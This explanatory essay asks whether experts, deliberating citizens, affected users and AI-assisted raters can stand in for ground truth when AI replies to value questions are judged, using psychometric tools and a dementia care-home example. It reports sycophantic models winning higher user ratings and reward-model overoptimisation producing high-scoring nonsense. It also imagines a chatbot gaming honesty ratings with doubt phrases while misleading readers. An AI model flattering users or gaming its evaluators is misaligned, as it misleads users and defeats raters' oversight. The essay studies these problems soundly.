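# Convergent validity among experts, deliberating citizens, affected users and AI-assisted raters as substitutes for ground truth on value questions

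## Value questions without an answer key, and four kinds of judge

In psychological measurement, convergent validity is the evidence that arises when different methods meant to measure the same thing give matching results. Psychologists need such evidence because they cannot observe anxiety or intelligence directly, so they have no definitive instrument against which to check a new test. People who train and evaluate AI systems face a similar difficulty with value questions, meaning questions about what someone ought to do or which of several goods should give way. When a user asks a chatbot such a question, there is often no answer key for marking the reply.

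When a value question has no answer key, researchers can use the verdicts of a group of judges, called a *stand-in*, instead. Four groups are candidates: experts, lay people who have deliberated, people whom the answer affects, and raters who work with an AI's help. One can treat their verdicts as rival measurements of an answer's quality and ask what follows when they agree. The groups may agree because each has picked up something true about the answer, or because they share a mistake.

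### From ratings to the generalization claim

A large language model first learns to continue text, which leaves it able to produce both good and bad replies to any question. Developers use human ratings to push it towards the good ones. In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes two replies to a prompt and a person marks the better one. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to many such choices so that it can score any reply, including those no person has read. They then train the language model further to produce replies with high scores. In the terms of *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), this is a move from per-instance human supervision, where every training case needs its own human verdict, to reusable evaluators that score many outputs.

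The reward model only estimates what raters would have chosen. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that when developers train too hard against it, the language model drifts into nonsense that still scores well. Developers counter this with a penalty that grows as the model's output moves away from what it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty keeps the text sensible, but it cannot correct wrong ratings. Raters may mark down a correct reply because they cannot follow it, and the model then learns to avoid such replies.

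On value questions, it is also unclear what the ratings measure. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% used preferences in place of values. The Delphi experiment illustrates the problem. Its makers trained a model on 1.75 million moral judgments, mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), critics objected to how narrow that group was, especially because the makers presented Delphi as a future source of moral judgment and not just as a record of what those people thought. A model that predicts raters' judgments well gives good moral advice only where the raters are right.

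*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) sorts tasks by how well people can check them. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria of success, and fuzzy tasks lack them. People still judge some fuzzy tasks reliably. For example, they can easily recognize a photograph of a bus, though it is hard to write down what makes it one. On other fuzzy tasks, human judgment is systematically wrong. Value questions seem to vary in the same way. Raters are plainly right to reject a reply that encourages a man to empty his father's savings account for a holiday, and they need no theory to do so, but there are other value questions that even careful people can't settle.

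The *generalization claim* is that a system trained on cases people can judge (E) also answers well on cases they cannot (H). All the direct evidence, from both training and testing, concerns E, but the claim concerns H. Bowkis and colleagues break this kind of inference into three conditions. Performance on the training task must reliably indicate performance on the task that matters; that link must survive the change from training to deployment; and the performance itself must survive the same change. They worry less about the change of setting, since developers can, for instance, keep training on data from deployment. They worry more about the link between the two tasks, because nobody can measure transfer to a task without some way of evaluating performance on it. They propose two solutions, a theory of generalization good enough to predict the transfer or a better way to judge the hard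 cases. Their subject is AI agents that do safety research, but value questions raise the same problem, and the four kinds of judge are attempts at the second solution.

### A daughter, her father and two replies

Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot about her father. He has early dementia, lives alone and refuses to move into a care home, and she asks whether she should move him anyway. The chatbot drafts two replies, which someone must rank. Reply A advises her to accept the refusal for now, arrange home nursing and a day centre, and agree with her father on what would change the plan. Reply B advises her to arrange the move soon, while he can still get used to a new place, and suggests ways to persuade him.

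Part of her question is hard because nobody knows yet whether her father will fall, leave the gas on, or settle in. Experts can be badly wrong about such things, but later evidence can correct them. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light, until Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 forced them to drop it, after which earlier answers could be judged right or wrong.

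Later events will not settle how much his safety should count against his wish, or which of his wishes should count. *Ethical dilemmas concerning autonomy* (Smebye, Kirkevold and Engedal, 2016) describes a dispute on the second point between the philosophers Ronald Dworkin and Agnieszka Jaworska. Dworkin holds that the interests that shaped a person's life before dementia should still govern after it begins. Jaworska replies that people with dementia can still value things, so long as their values are consistent and they can rank them, and that their present interests therefore count too. If the father always told his children that he would never become a burden to them, and now refuses to leave his house, Dworkin's view favours the old conviction, while Jaworska's leaves room for the refusal. The family could use a memory test to find out how much he retains, but the result would not settle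 which philosopher is right.

Smebye and colleagues' interviews about nine people with dementia in Norway include smaller versions of the same problem. A visiting nurse found one woman fully dressed in bed in the morning, doubted her claim that she had already been up, and let it pass because insisting on a wash would have felt "disrespectful". The woman had incontinence and frequent urinary infections, and her daughter sometimes did get her to shower. More information about infections would help, but it would not determine what respecting her required. Later discoveries may therefore never settle a value question, and philosophers dispute whether every such question has a single right answer.

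Having another language model do the ranking does not solve this problem. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) compares it to students marking each other's homework. A model can judge another's moral sensitivity only if it has that sensitivity itself, which is what is in doubt. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, had models label moral judgments without human supervision, using a method that looks for labels that cohere with one another. Training on those labels worked at least as well as training on human ones. But one of the benchmarks they used to show this, the Norm Bank, is the collection of human judgments behind Delphi, so the standard was again human judgment.

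### The four stand-ins

For the daughter's question, the experts are geriatricians and ethicists. A geriatrician has watched many families make this decision and knows how dementia tends to progress. An ethicist knows arguments that a tired relative won't think of. Both are also less likely than a casual rater to mark a reply down merely because it is difficult. Their typical errors come from having learned from the same books and teachers. They tend to go wrong on the same cases (*correlated error*, in psychometrics), so a tenth expert may add little to the first. Bowkis and colleagues describe the same danger among reviewers of research, who share biases, and in whole fields, which share assumptions and methods.

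Occupation seems to affect how people judge this decision. Samsi, Cole and Manthorpe (2019), in *Multiple Perspectives on What (If Any) Is an Optimal Time*, interviewed 20 social workers, 20 care home managers, 20 family carers and five people with dementia about when to move into a care home. The social workers put risk and safety at home first, though they and the managers also valued the person's wishes. Family carers spoke of stress, guilt and a tipping point. The social workers may be right to give risk that much weight, but if they are wrong, interviewing 20 more social workers would not reveal it.

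Lay people who deliberate have no professional habit to overcome. A panel might consist of 20 strangers who read a briefing, question witnesses, argue for a weekend and then rank the replies. Their verdict is attractive because they have heard both sides and, unlike the family, have nothing to gain. Their errors typically come from how the organisers word the question, write the briefing and pick the witnesses. The panel may rank the replies differently if the briefing opens with figures on falls and kitchen fires than if it opens with a resident's account of losing her garden. A second panel with the same briefing would probably lean the same way, so repeating the exercise would not reveal the bias.

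The affected people have the strongest claim to a say, and they know things that no briefing contains. Their judgment has two weaknesses, momentary satisfaction and self-interest. The evidence for the weakness of momentary satisfaction is now fairly good:

- In two experiments, one with hypothetical and one with live conversations, participants rated a flattering model's replies 9% higher in quality, as *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports.
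- In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% wanted to go on talking to the flatterer. They tended to say that it understood them best. They were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.
- Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, told one version of a model to put accuracy ahead of agreement. Under pressure from a user who pushed wrong answers it was accurate 81.9% of the time, against 59.6% for the same model without special instructions. People who talked with the more accurate version found it less respectful and less satisfying.

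Naveed and Fain's result shows that approval and accuracy can rank the same assistants in opposite orders. It does not show that anyone marked down a particular correct answer, because the accuracy figures come from a benchmark of factual questions, while the participants discussed contested policies or revised emails.

An exhausted carer would welcome a reply that tells her she may stop, largely out of self-interest rather than concern for her father. Smebye and colleagues found that the carer's autonomy conflicted with that of the person with dementia. The father has interests too, and may prefer not to see how badly he is coping. User ratings would include the daughter's view but not his, because the answer affects him but he is not the user. Families often leave out the person with dementia too. Lord, Livingston and colleagues (2016), in *How people with dementia and their families decide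 about moving*, found that the person with dementia frequently resented having so little say. *Deciding upon Transition to Residential Care for Persons Living with Dementia* found that relatives in Iranian families in Sweden almost always left that person out of the decision.

Raters with an AI assistant are the newest of the four. An assistant can find relevant facts, lay out objections and split a long reply into parts that a person can check, which should help on the cases where unaided raters fail. The typical error is deferring to the assistant. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had people judge 3,957 safety-related items that had an answer key. Committees of three were right on 62.5% of items without help, 61.7% when a model offered candidate answers with reasons, and 64.5% when a model divided up the task and filled in the parts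 it was sure of. But on the items that the comparison model got wrong on its own, the committees' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with the first kind of help and from 36.2% to 21.8% with the second. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational and do not identify an effect of the assistance. They could see the drop only because they had the key. On the care-home question, which has no key, the same deference would look like several people agreeing with a sound answer.

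### Measurement terms

A measurement's *construct* is the thing it aims at but cannot observe directly. For the daughter's two replies, the construct is how well each answers a value question. In *Inter-rater agreement of the Quality of Life-Alzheimer's Disease (QoL-AD)* (Römhild, Fleischer and colleagues, 2018), it was quality of life in dementia, measured with 13 questions, each scored from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). It is easy to swap one construct for another without noticing. Asking carers how good a person's life is, for example, measures a different construct from asking them how good the person would say it is. Carers of people with dementia tend to rate the person's quality of life lower than the person does. In the pooled studies of *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives*, the gap was 0.53 standard deviations when carers gave their own view and 0.25 when they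 answered as the person would.

*Reliability* is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated under the same conditions. A geriatrician who ranks 50 pairs of replies in March and ranks 47 of them the same way in April is reliable. *Validity* is the degree to which a measurement justifies the conclusions people draw from it about the construct. A rater who always prefers the longer reply would be perfectly reliable, but it would be invalid to infer from her choices that longer replies give better advice. Agreement between different methods is one part of the case for validity. Psychologists check for this agreement with a multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations among several constructs, each measured by several methods.

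*Correlation* describes how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. The usual coefficient, r, is the covariance of the two sets divided by the product of their standard deviations, and runs from −1 to 1. If a geriatrician gives three replies 2, 3 and 4 points out of ten and an ethicist gives them 7, 8 and 9, then r = 1, although they never give the same score. Römhild and colleagues criticise earlier dementia research for reading correlation as agreement. In their own data, people with dementia who lived at home rated their lives at 33.5 on average, on a scale from 13 to 52, while their family carers rated them at 28.8. In care homes, where staff gave the second rating instead of family, the averages were much closer, at 32.5 and 31.5.

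For verdicts in categories, such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable", the simplest measure is the share of cases on which two judges agree. Some of that agreement would occur by luck. *Kappa* corrects for it:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is the agreement beyond chance that the judges achieved, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved, as *Measuring agreement among several raters* explains. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

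Suppose an ethicist and a user each accept 90 of 100 replies and give the same verdict on 84. Two judges who accepted replies at random at that rate would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. So κ = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. The ethicist and the user agree on 84% of replies, but almost all of that agreement could arise by chance because both accept most replies. The value of κ depends on how chance is defined. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* lists several definitions, including one in which each judge tosses a fair coin. Under that definition, the expected chance agreement, p_e, is 0.5 and κ rises to 0.68.

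Real data can also combine high raw agreement with a low kappa. When Smart and colleagues checked their reading of the 94 papers, annotators agreed 86.8% of the time on whose values a paper referred to, but the mean kappa was only 0.299. On whether a paper defined values at all, the question behind their 79% figure, agreement was 75.1% and kappa was 0.221, so that figure is less reliable than it looks.

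Kappa also helps show whether the daughter could speak for her father. In Römhild and colleagues' study, kappas between people with dementia and their carers were below 0.20 on every single question except marriage, where kappa was 0.26. The researchers concluded that a carer's rating adds a perspective but is not a valid substitute. Harrison Dening, King and colleagues (2016), in *Advance Care Planning in Dementia*, interviewed 60 people with early dementia who still had the capacity to decide, and asked a relative or friend of each to predict which life-sustaining treatments the person would want. Agreement between the predictions and the person's own answers was poor to moderate. The people with dementia were often unsure, but they could state their preferences when asked, and the father in the care-home case could probably state a preference between the two replies.

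## Testing a measure with a multitrait-multimethod matrix

Harrison Dening and colleagues could check a relative's prediction against what the person with dementia had told them. A researcher who compares experts' and users' ratings of a chatbot's replies has only the two sets of scores, and a single correlation can't show whether the groups agree because both recognise good advice or because both like confident prose. To address this problem, Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring several qualities, each by several methods, and comparing all the correlations. Psychologists still use this approach.

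The multitrait-multimethod matrix was developed for tests of personality and ability, so the qualities being measured are called *traits*. For chatbot replies, a trait is a quality such as honesty, and a method is a group of judges. Every score reflects both the trait and the method. *Method variance* is the part of the variation in scores that comes from the method, and estimating it requires more than one trait and more than one method.

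### The cells and the criteria

Suppose that experts and users each rate the same replies for honesty and for respect for the person's choice. The matrix then contains four kinds of correlation:

- Same trait, same method: the experts' honesty ratings correlated with the honesty ratings they give the same replies a month later. These are the reliabilities.
- Same trait, different methods: the experts' honesty ratings correlated with the users' honesty ratings. Campbell and Fiske call these the validity values.
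- Different traits, same method: the experts' honesty ratings correlated with the experts' respect ratings.
- Different traits, different methods: the experts' honesty ratings correlated with the users' respect ratings. These pairs share neither trait nor method, so they serve as a baseline.

A good measure should meet four criteria. Its validity values should be significantly above zero and large enough to justify further work. Each value should exceed the baseline correlations in its row and column, since two groups' honesty ratings should correlate more strongly with each other than one group's honesty ratings do with the other's respect ratings. Each value should also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method, because otherwise the scores depend more on who is judging than on what they are judging. Finally, the traits should relate to one another in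 the same pattern under every method. If experts' honesty ratings correlate more strongly with their respect ratings than with their brevity ratings, the same should be true of users' ratings.

Agreement above zero is evidence of convergent validity, and the other criteria concern discriminant validity. Campbell and Fiske insisted on discriminant validity because anyone who proposes a new construct means it to differ from others. Someone measuring honesty, for example, means something other than warmth or polish, and can check whether the scores reflect the difference. Psychologists had already rejected a measure on these grounds. In 1936, R. L. Thorndike compared a test of social intelligence with a test of general mental alertness. Three parts of the social intelligence test correlated between 0.23 and 0.31 with one another, which was lower than the typical correlation between parts of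 the two tests that shared neither trait nor method. The comparison therefore gave no sign that social intelligence was a separate ability.

A high correlation can also be misleading on its own. Burwen and Campbell interviewed 57 people about their fathers, bosses and peers. Attitudes to father and boss correlated at 0.64, which looks like good evidence for a general attitude to authority. But attitudes to father and to peers, who have no authority, correlated at 0.65. The researchers also measured each attitude with a checklist of descriptive words, and the two measures of attitude to the boss correlated at −0.10.

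Campbell and Fiske collected about a dozen such matrices, and in most of them method variance exceeded trait variance. One used data from Kelley and Krey, who in 1934 measured schoolchildren's honesty with classmates' ratings and a word-association test. The two measures correlated at only 0.12. Classmates' ratings of honesty and courtesy correlated at 0.74, nearly as high as the reliability of their honesty ratings, 0.80. The ratings evidently reflected a consistent general opinion of each child, with little that was specific to honesty.

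The methods also need to be independent, which Campbell and Fiske treat as a matter of degree. Agreement between two nearly identical methods measures reliability, agreement between two very different methods is evidence of validity, and most pairs lie in between. In their best data, 124 trainee clinical psychologists rated themselves and the teammates they had lived with for six days, and an assessment staff rated them too. For assertiveness, the staff's ratings correlated at 0.71 with the teammates' ratings, while the teammates' ratings correlated at 0.46 with the trainees' self-ratings. But the staff had seen the teammates' ratings before giving their own, which may have raised the first correlation. Similarly, a deliberating panel that has spent a Saturday questioning a geriatrician is not independent of the experts, and may agree with them partly because it is repeating what it heard.

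### An invented matrix for honesty and respect

The following figures are invented. Experts and users each rate 200 chatbot replies to questions like the daughter's about her father. They score each reply for honesty and for respect for the person's choice. Reliabilities are in brackets.

| | Experts: honesty | Experts: respect | Users: honesty | Users: respect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: honesty | (0.85) | | | |
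| Experts: respect | 0.40 | (0.85) | | |
| Users: honesty | 0.55 | 0.30 | (0.80) | |
| Users: respect | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.70 | (0.80) |

The validity values are 0.55 for honesty and 0.45 for respect. Both are well above 0.14, the approximate threshold for statistical significance at the 5% level with 200 replies. They also exceed the baseline correlations, 0.35 and 0.30. Experts' honesty ratings predicted users' honesty ratings better than they predicted users' respect ratings. If both groups had merely rewarded the same confident prose, the two correlations would have been about equal.

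Among experts, honesty and respect ratings correlate at 0.40, below the validity value for honesty and slightly below the one for respect. Among users, they correlate at 0.70, well above both validity values. The users' ratings therefore fail the criterion that ratings of the same trait should correlate more strongly across groups than ratings of different traits do within a group. Users' honesty ratings predict their own respect ratings better than they predict experts' honesty ratings.

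The most likely reason is that users rate their general impression of the reply. For example, a user who feels comforted gives high marks for both honesty and respect. Psychologists call this a halo effect. E. L. Thorndike suspected it in 1920 when he found that ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63, which seemed far too high.

The 0.70 correlation between users' honesty and respect ratings must come largely from something in the users' judging that the experts do not share. The baseline correlations count against the alternative explanation, that honesty and respect really do go together in advice of this kind and experts separate them artificially. If the two qualities were nearly the same, an expert's honesty rating should predict users' respect ratings almost as well as it predicts their honesty ratings, but the correlations are 0.35 and 0.55 respectively.

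With only two traits, each group gives one correlation between them, which is too few to check whether the traits relate in the same pattern under each method. A third trait, such as usefulness, would give three correlations per group.

Unreliable ratings make agreement look weaker than it is, and a standard correction estimates by how much. Suppose each score is a true score plus random error, and the errors in one set of scores are unrelated to anything in the other. The errors then leave the covariance between the sets unchanged, but they enlarge both standard deviations, so the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the reliabilities. Reversing this for honesty gives

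0.55 / √(0.85 × 0.80) ≈ 0.67

So if both groups rated with perfect consistency, their honesty ratings would correlate at about 0.67. Comparing this with the uncorrected 0.70 would misleadingly suggest that users almost pass, because the same correction raises 0.70 to 0.70 / √(0.80 × 0.80), or about 0.88, and widens the gap. The 0.88 is probably too high, because the formula assumes unrelated errors, and a user who rates both qualities in one sitting brings the same passing mood to both.

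The correction deals only with random error. If users would form the same general impression of a reply next month, that impression raises the reliability and stays in the corrected figure. The matrix can also miss a bias that affects a single trait. If experts and users both mistake bluntness for honesty, and neither group confuses it with respect, the validity value for honesty rises and every comparison improves. Adding traits doesn't expose this correlated error.

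### Estimating trait and method separately

The criteria are rules of thumb, and later psychologists tried to replace them with statistical models. In a *factor model*, a rating is a weighted sum of unobserved quantities. For example, the users' honesty rating of a reply would be the reply's honesty times one weight, plus their general impression of it times another, plus error. The researcher looks for weights that reproduce the observed correlations.

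The invented matrix shows why this is hard. Split the experts' 0.40 into a part *a* that comes from the traits and a part that comes from the experts' general impression, and split the users' 0.70 into *b* and a part from the users' impression. Assume that the two groups' impressions are unrelated. In the model, any correlation that comes from two traits is the product of their two weights and the correlation between the traits. So *a* × *b* uses the same numbers as the product of the two baseline correlations, only in a different order, and

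*a* × *b* = 0.35 × 0.30 = 0.105

If the experts have no general impression, *a* is 0.40, *b* is about 0.26, and the users' general impression accounts for 0.44 of their correlation. If the experts' impression accounts for 0.10 of their correlation, *a* is 0.30, *b* is 0.35, and the users' impression accounts for 0.35. Both solutions fit the matrix perfectly because the matrix has only six correlations, while the model has seven unknowns even if each group's impression weighs equally on both traits: four trait weights, the correlation between the traits, and the strengths of the two groups' impressions.

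In theory, more traits and methods help. Three of each give 36 correlations for estimating the 24 unknowns in the fullest model, which allows traits to correlate with each other and methods to do the same. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, describe this model as the conceptual gold standard because it treats traits and methods alike. They report that in practice the software often fails to find a solution or returns an impossible one, such as a negative variance, even on data simulated to fit the model.

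One problem is that a factor common to all the scores can count as either trait or method. Campbell and Fiske discuss a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that had verbal and pictorial questions. Philip Vernon estimated that 61% of the systematic variance came from one general factor. That factor could have been practical competence, which the test was meant to measure, or skill at multiple-choice tests, and the matrix gave no way to tell which. In ratings of chatbot replies, a general factor could be the overall quality of the advice or a shared liking for fluent prose.

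Psychologists have proposed simpler models that are easier to estimate. One assumes that the methods are unrelated, as the calculation above did. Another drops the method factor for one method, and a third replaces method factors with correlated errors. Each gives more stable estimates by making an assumption about method effects, and experts have not agreed on which to use. Marsh and colleagues say that as a result some researchers return to the 1959 criteria, and others abandon the approach.

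Their own proposal keeps the criteria but improves the correlations used to check them. A researcher measures each combination of trait and method with several questions, fits a model that removes random error from those questions, and computes the matrix from what remains. Statistical tests then compare the different kinds of correlation, which replaces judging by eye whether one group is higher. The framework does not divide each score into trait and method. This avoids the main source of estimation trouble, but it also means the framework cannot be used to estimate how much of a score is halo. The framework restates the criteria as five, adding that different traits should correlate about equally strongly under each method. The invented matrix would fail this criterion, because its different traits correlate at 0.40 among experts and 0.70 among users.

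Marsh and colleagues tried this on 18,047 eighth-grade students from Australia, Hong Kong, Slovenia and the United States. They measured five traits, such as self-concept (how good students think they are at a subject) and achievement, in five school subjects, which served as the methods. The same trait in different subjects correlated at 0.43 on average, 0.28 above the baseline of different traits in different subjects. But this was only 0.04 above the correlation between different traits in the same subject, and for mathematics the difference was zero. In a sample this large, a gap of 0.04 is statistically significant but still small. The study has limited bearing on judges, because its methods were school subjects and the students themselves supplied everything except the achievement scores.

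The framework treats traits and methods symmetrically. Self-concept in mathematics correlated at 0.51 with self-concept in physics and at 0.35 with extrinsic motivation in mathematics. The gap of 0.16 is a success for someone interested in the trait but a failure for someone interested in the subject. Campbell and Fiske had already observed that a response habit one researcher wants to remove may be the trait another wants to study. On value questions, users' general impression of a reply is noise to someone who wants to measure honesty, but it may be what a company wants to know about its product. And if the daughter and the ethicist rate a reply differently because they stand in different relations to the father, the difference is not an error just because the framework classes it as method variance.

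### Interchangeable and structurally different raters

Whether a difference between judges is noise depends partly on how the researcher chose them. The psychologist Michael Eid and colleagues distinguish *interchangeable* raters, who are a random draw from one population, from *structurally different* raters, who each have a particular relation to the thing they rate. If 20 strangers deliberate about the father's move, 20 others from the same population could replace them, but nobody else could take the place of the father or his daughter.

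When raters are interchangeable, a researcher can average their ratings and treat each rater's departure from the average as sampling error. Adding raters then brings the average closer to the view of the population they come from. When raters are structurally different, the average has no clear meaning. The average of the daughter's and the geriatrician's ratings, for example, does not estimate anyone's view. One option is to choose one type of rater as the reference and model the others as systematic departures from it, using the model that drops one method factor. Setting the experts' general impression to zero, which attributed 0.44 of the users' correlation to the users' own general impression, was such a choice. It defines honesty by the experts' view. A researcher can defend that for a medical fact, but on a value question it assumes part of what the study was meant to find out.

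The four groups are structurally different, while judges within a group are often close to interchangeable. High agreement among 20 geriatricians is therefore evidence of the reliability of geriatricians, and only agreement with the other groups can add convergent validity. To compare the four groups on three qualities, such as honesty, respect and usefulness, a researcher would need every group to rate the same replies for each quality. The 12 sets of scores would give 66 correlations, of which 18 are validity values, 12 are correlations between traits within a group and 36 are baseline correlations. Two groups are enough for a first look at convergence, as Campbell and Fiske point out, but there is always another quality to test for discriminant validity. Showing that honesty ratings differ from respect ratings does not show that they differ from warmth ratings.

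### Whether correlations can show what causes a score

Denny Borsboom and colleagues have a more basic objection. They hold that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations between scores don't establish this, because the same matrix can arise from many different causes. A measure could therefore meet every one of Campbell and Fiske's criteria without responding to the attribute at all.

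Experts and users might both give high honesty marks to replies that contain phrases such as "I can't be certain", whatever the rest of the reply claims. These phrases have little to do with respect for the person's choice, so honesty ratings would agree across groups and stay distinct from respect ratings. The matrix would then appear to support the honesty measure, even though a chatbot could score well on it by expressing doubt at the start of each reply and then misleading the reader.

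The objection is correct about what validity is, but the matrix can still be evidence because different causes would produce different matrices. If a general impression were the only cause of the scores, the validity values would be no higher than the baseline, so higher values rule it out as the only cause. Campbell and Fiske similarly argued that any single measure fits countless interpretations and that adding a second reduces them. Some interpretations always remain, and the explanation based on phrases of doubt would be among them.

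An experiment can test some of the rest. A researcher could take a reply that recommends home nursing, delete the sentence admitting that a nurse may not be there when the father falls, and show the two versions to different judges. If honesty ratings drop and respect ratings stay the same, honesty has caused a difference in the scores. Adding phrases of doubt to a misleading reply would show whether judges respond to the phrases themselves. Such experiments work for qualities that someone can change deliberately, like honesty. They are harder to design for how good an answer to a value question is, because a researcher must first decide what makes a reply better, and because people dispute whether this attribute meets Borsboom's requirement that it exist.

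### Fifty-six AI benchmarks

The most extensive use of these ideas on AI systems concerns benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks. Seventeen of the benchmarks were meant to test capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 safety-related concepts such as bias, privacy, ethics and refusal of harmful requests. The researchers grouped benchmarks meant to measure similar things under one concept, then calculated how similarly each pair of benchmarks ranked the models.

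They first removed eight benchmarks. Four were so easy that the best models barely outscored average ones. Scores on the other four depended on whether answers had the expected format. One of these marked "west" wrong when the expected answer was "west north", although the instructions asked for a single word. On the four format-sensitive benchmarks, the team's scores correlated at only 0.25 with those of an earlier large evaluation, compared with 0.74 on the ten other benchmarks the two evaluations shared. The main analyses used the remaining 48.

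Capability benchmarks agreed with one another but, except for summarization, two benchmarks for the same capability agreed no more closely than two for different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge. They therefore did not distinguish between those capabilities. Safety benchmarks for refusal, detecting unsafe content and bias often correlated near zero, or negatively, with other benchmarks under the same label.

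A second analysis used answers to individual questions from the 37 benchmarks where each answer was either right or wrong. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues predicted held-out answers in two ways, giving each model either one ability score for both benchmarks or a separate score for each. If separate scores predict better, the benchmarks probably measure different things. They measured accuracy by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Separate scores raised the AUC by 0.012 on average for pairs of capability benchmarks and by 0.032 for pairs under the same safety concept.

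When an ethics benchmark was paired with a capability benchmark, the gain was also 0.012. So one general ability score predicted a model's answers to ethics questions about as well as its answers on capability tests. The correlations alone don't show whether this is because more capable models also handle ethical questions better or because the benchmarks, like almost any benchmark, reward careful reading and good test technique.

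The study also found that benchmarks clearly distinguished two kinds of refusal. Some benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and others test whether it refuses harmless ones out of excess caution. Developers made the second kind because a model can pass the first by refusing everything. Scores on the two kinds had an average correlation of −0.42, and using separate scores improved prediction by 0.062, more than for any other pair of concepts. Benchmarks can therefore measure concepts separately when developers design them around the distinction.

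Desai and colleagues then looked for method variance. For bias, they compared scores for gender and race. If the benchmarks measured gender bias and racial bias, gender scores from two benchmarks should correlate more strongly than gender and race scores from one benchmark. The opposite happened, by a margin of 0.72. Scores from the same benchmark correlated whatever group they concerned, while scores for the same group on different benchmarks mostly did not.

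Scoring format was also related to the correlations. Some benchmarks are multiple-choice, some compare a short answer with a fixed text, and some have another language model judge a free response. For the benchmarks on reasoning, comprehension and refusal, the team used a regression to test whether two benchmarks correlated more highly when they shared a concept or a format. The coefficient was 0.138 for a shared concept and 0.275 for a shared format. When the team reduced format to two categories, judged by a language model or not, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058.

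These coefficients come from benchmarks for three concepts, so they don't necessarily represent all 48. Format and concept also overlap in that group, because nearly all the refusal benchmarks use a language-model judge and none of the reasoning benchmarks do. That leaves a regression few cases for separating the two. One of those cases supports the finding, since a refusal benchmark with multiple-choice questions behaved more like other multiple-choice tests than like other refusal tests.

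Finally, the team examined individual benchmarks whose labels looked doubtful. BBQ is a set of questions about social situations that tests for stereotypes, and its accuracy score is often the only bias result that companies report for new models. One item says that Maria and John go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model that associates strength with men would answer "John", but a model that reads carelessly might too. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). As a check, the team applied the same procedure to a benchmark for excessive refusal, and the results clearly supported its existing label over any capability.

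The main patterns held in separate analyses of models from before and after October 2024, and with a different language model as the default judge. The gap between scoring format and concept was larger among the newer models. However, the benchmarks do not form a full matrix, because nobody designed them to measure every concept with every format. The analysis also did not remove the effect of general ability, which probably raises correlations among all the capability tests. A low correlation between two safety benchmarks may mean that the concept has several separate parts, rather than that a test is faulty.

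When a study compares stand-ins for ground truth, differences between the groups can easily mix who was judging with how they recorded their judgment. Experts may fill in a detailed form while users click a thumbs-up, and panel members may write a joint statement that a language model scores afterwards. Although benchmarks are not judges, the format effects among them are large enough that a study of stand-ins should either give every group the same form or give each group several forms.

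### Six traits of simulated users

A full matrix with a better result comes from research on simulated users, which are language models instructed to act as particular people. Developers use them to train and test assistants. For an ordinary person known only from a chat log, there is no record of their personality against which to check the simulation. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, therefore compared each simulated person with itself. They measured six personality traits, among them respectfulness, assertiveness and creative imagination, in three ways:

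- The simulated person rated itself on a questionnaire five times, with the questions in a different order each time, and the researchers took the median.
- It chose what to do in 30 described situations, where each option had a fixed score.
- It answered 18 open questions about its behaviour, and another language model scored the answers.

The researchers did this for 75 well-known people and fictional characters and for 200 personas, each built from one real conversation with a chatbot. They applied three of Campbell and Fiske's criteria, leaving out the one about patterns among the traits. For the 75 well-known personas, agreement across methods was significantly above zero in 99% of tests, exceeded the baseline in 79%, and exceeded the correlations between different traits measured by the same method in 71%. All three criteria were met in 68% of tests, and in 75% and 63% for the two sets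 of personas built from conversations.

This is a strong result compared with the matrices that Campbell and Fiske collected, but it varied by trait. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test. Among the well-known personas, creative imagination's correlation across methods exceeded the correlations between different traits measured by the same method in only 18% of tests, so much of its apparent agreement probably came from the method.

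The study's weakness is that one language model produced all three measurements of each persona. If the model tends toward a certain type of character, its questionnaire answers, choices and open answers may all reflect that tendency, and so agree without revealing much about the person it is meant to imitate. The well-known personas allowed a partial check, because visitors to a website had voted on their personalities. Across personas and traits, the choices in situations correlated at 0.80 with the persona's self-report and at 0.57 with the visitors' votes. For the open answers, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.52.

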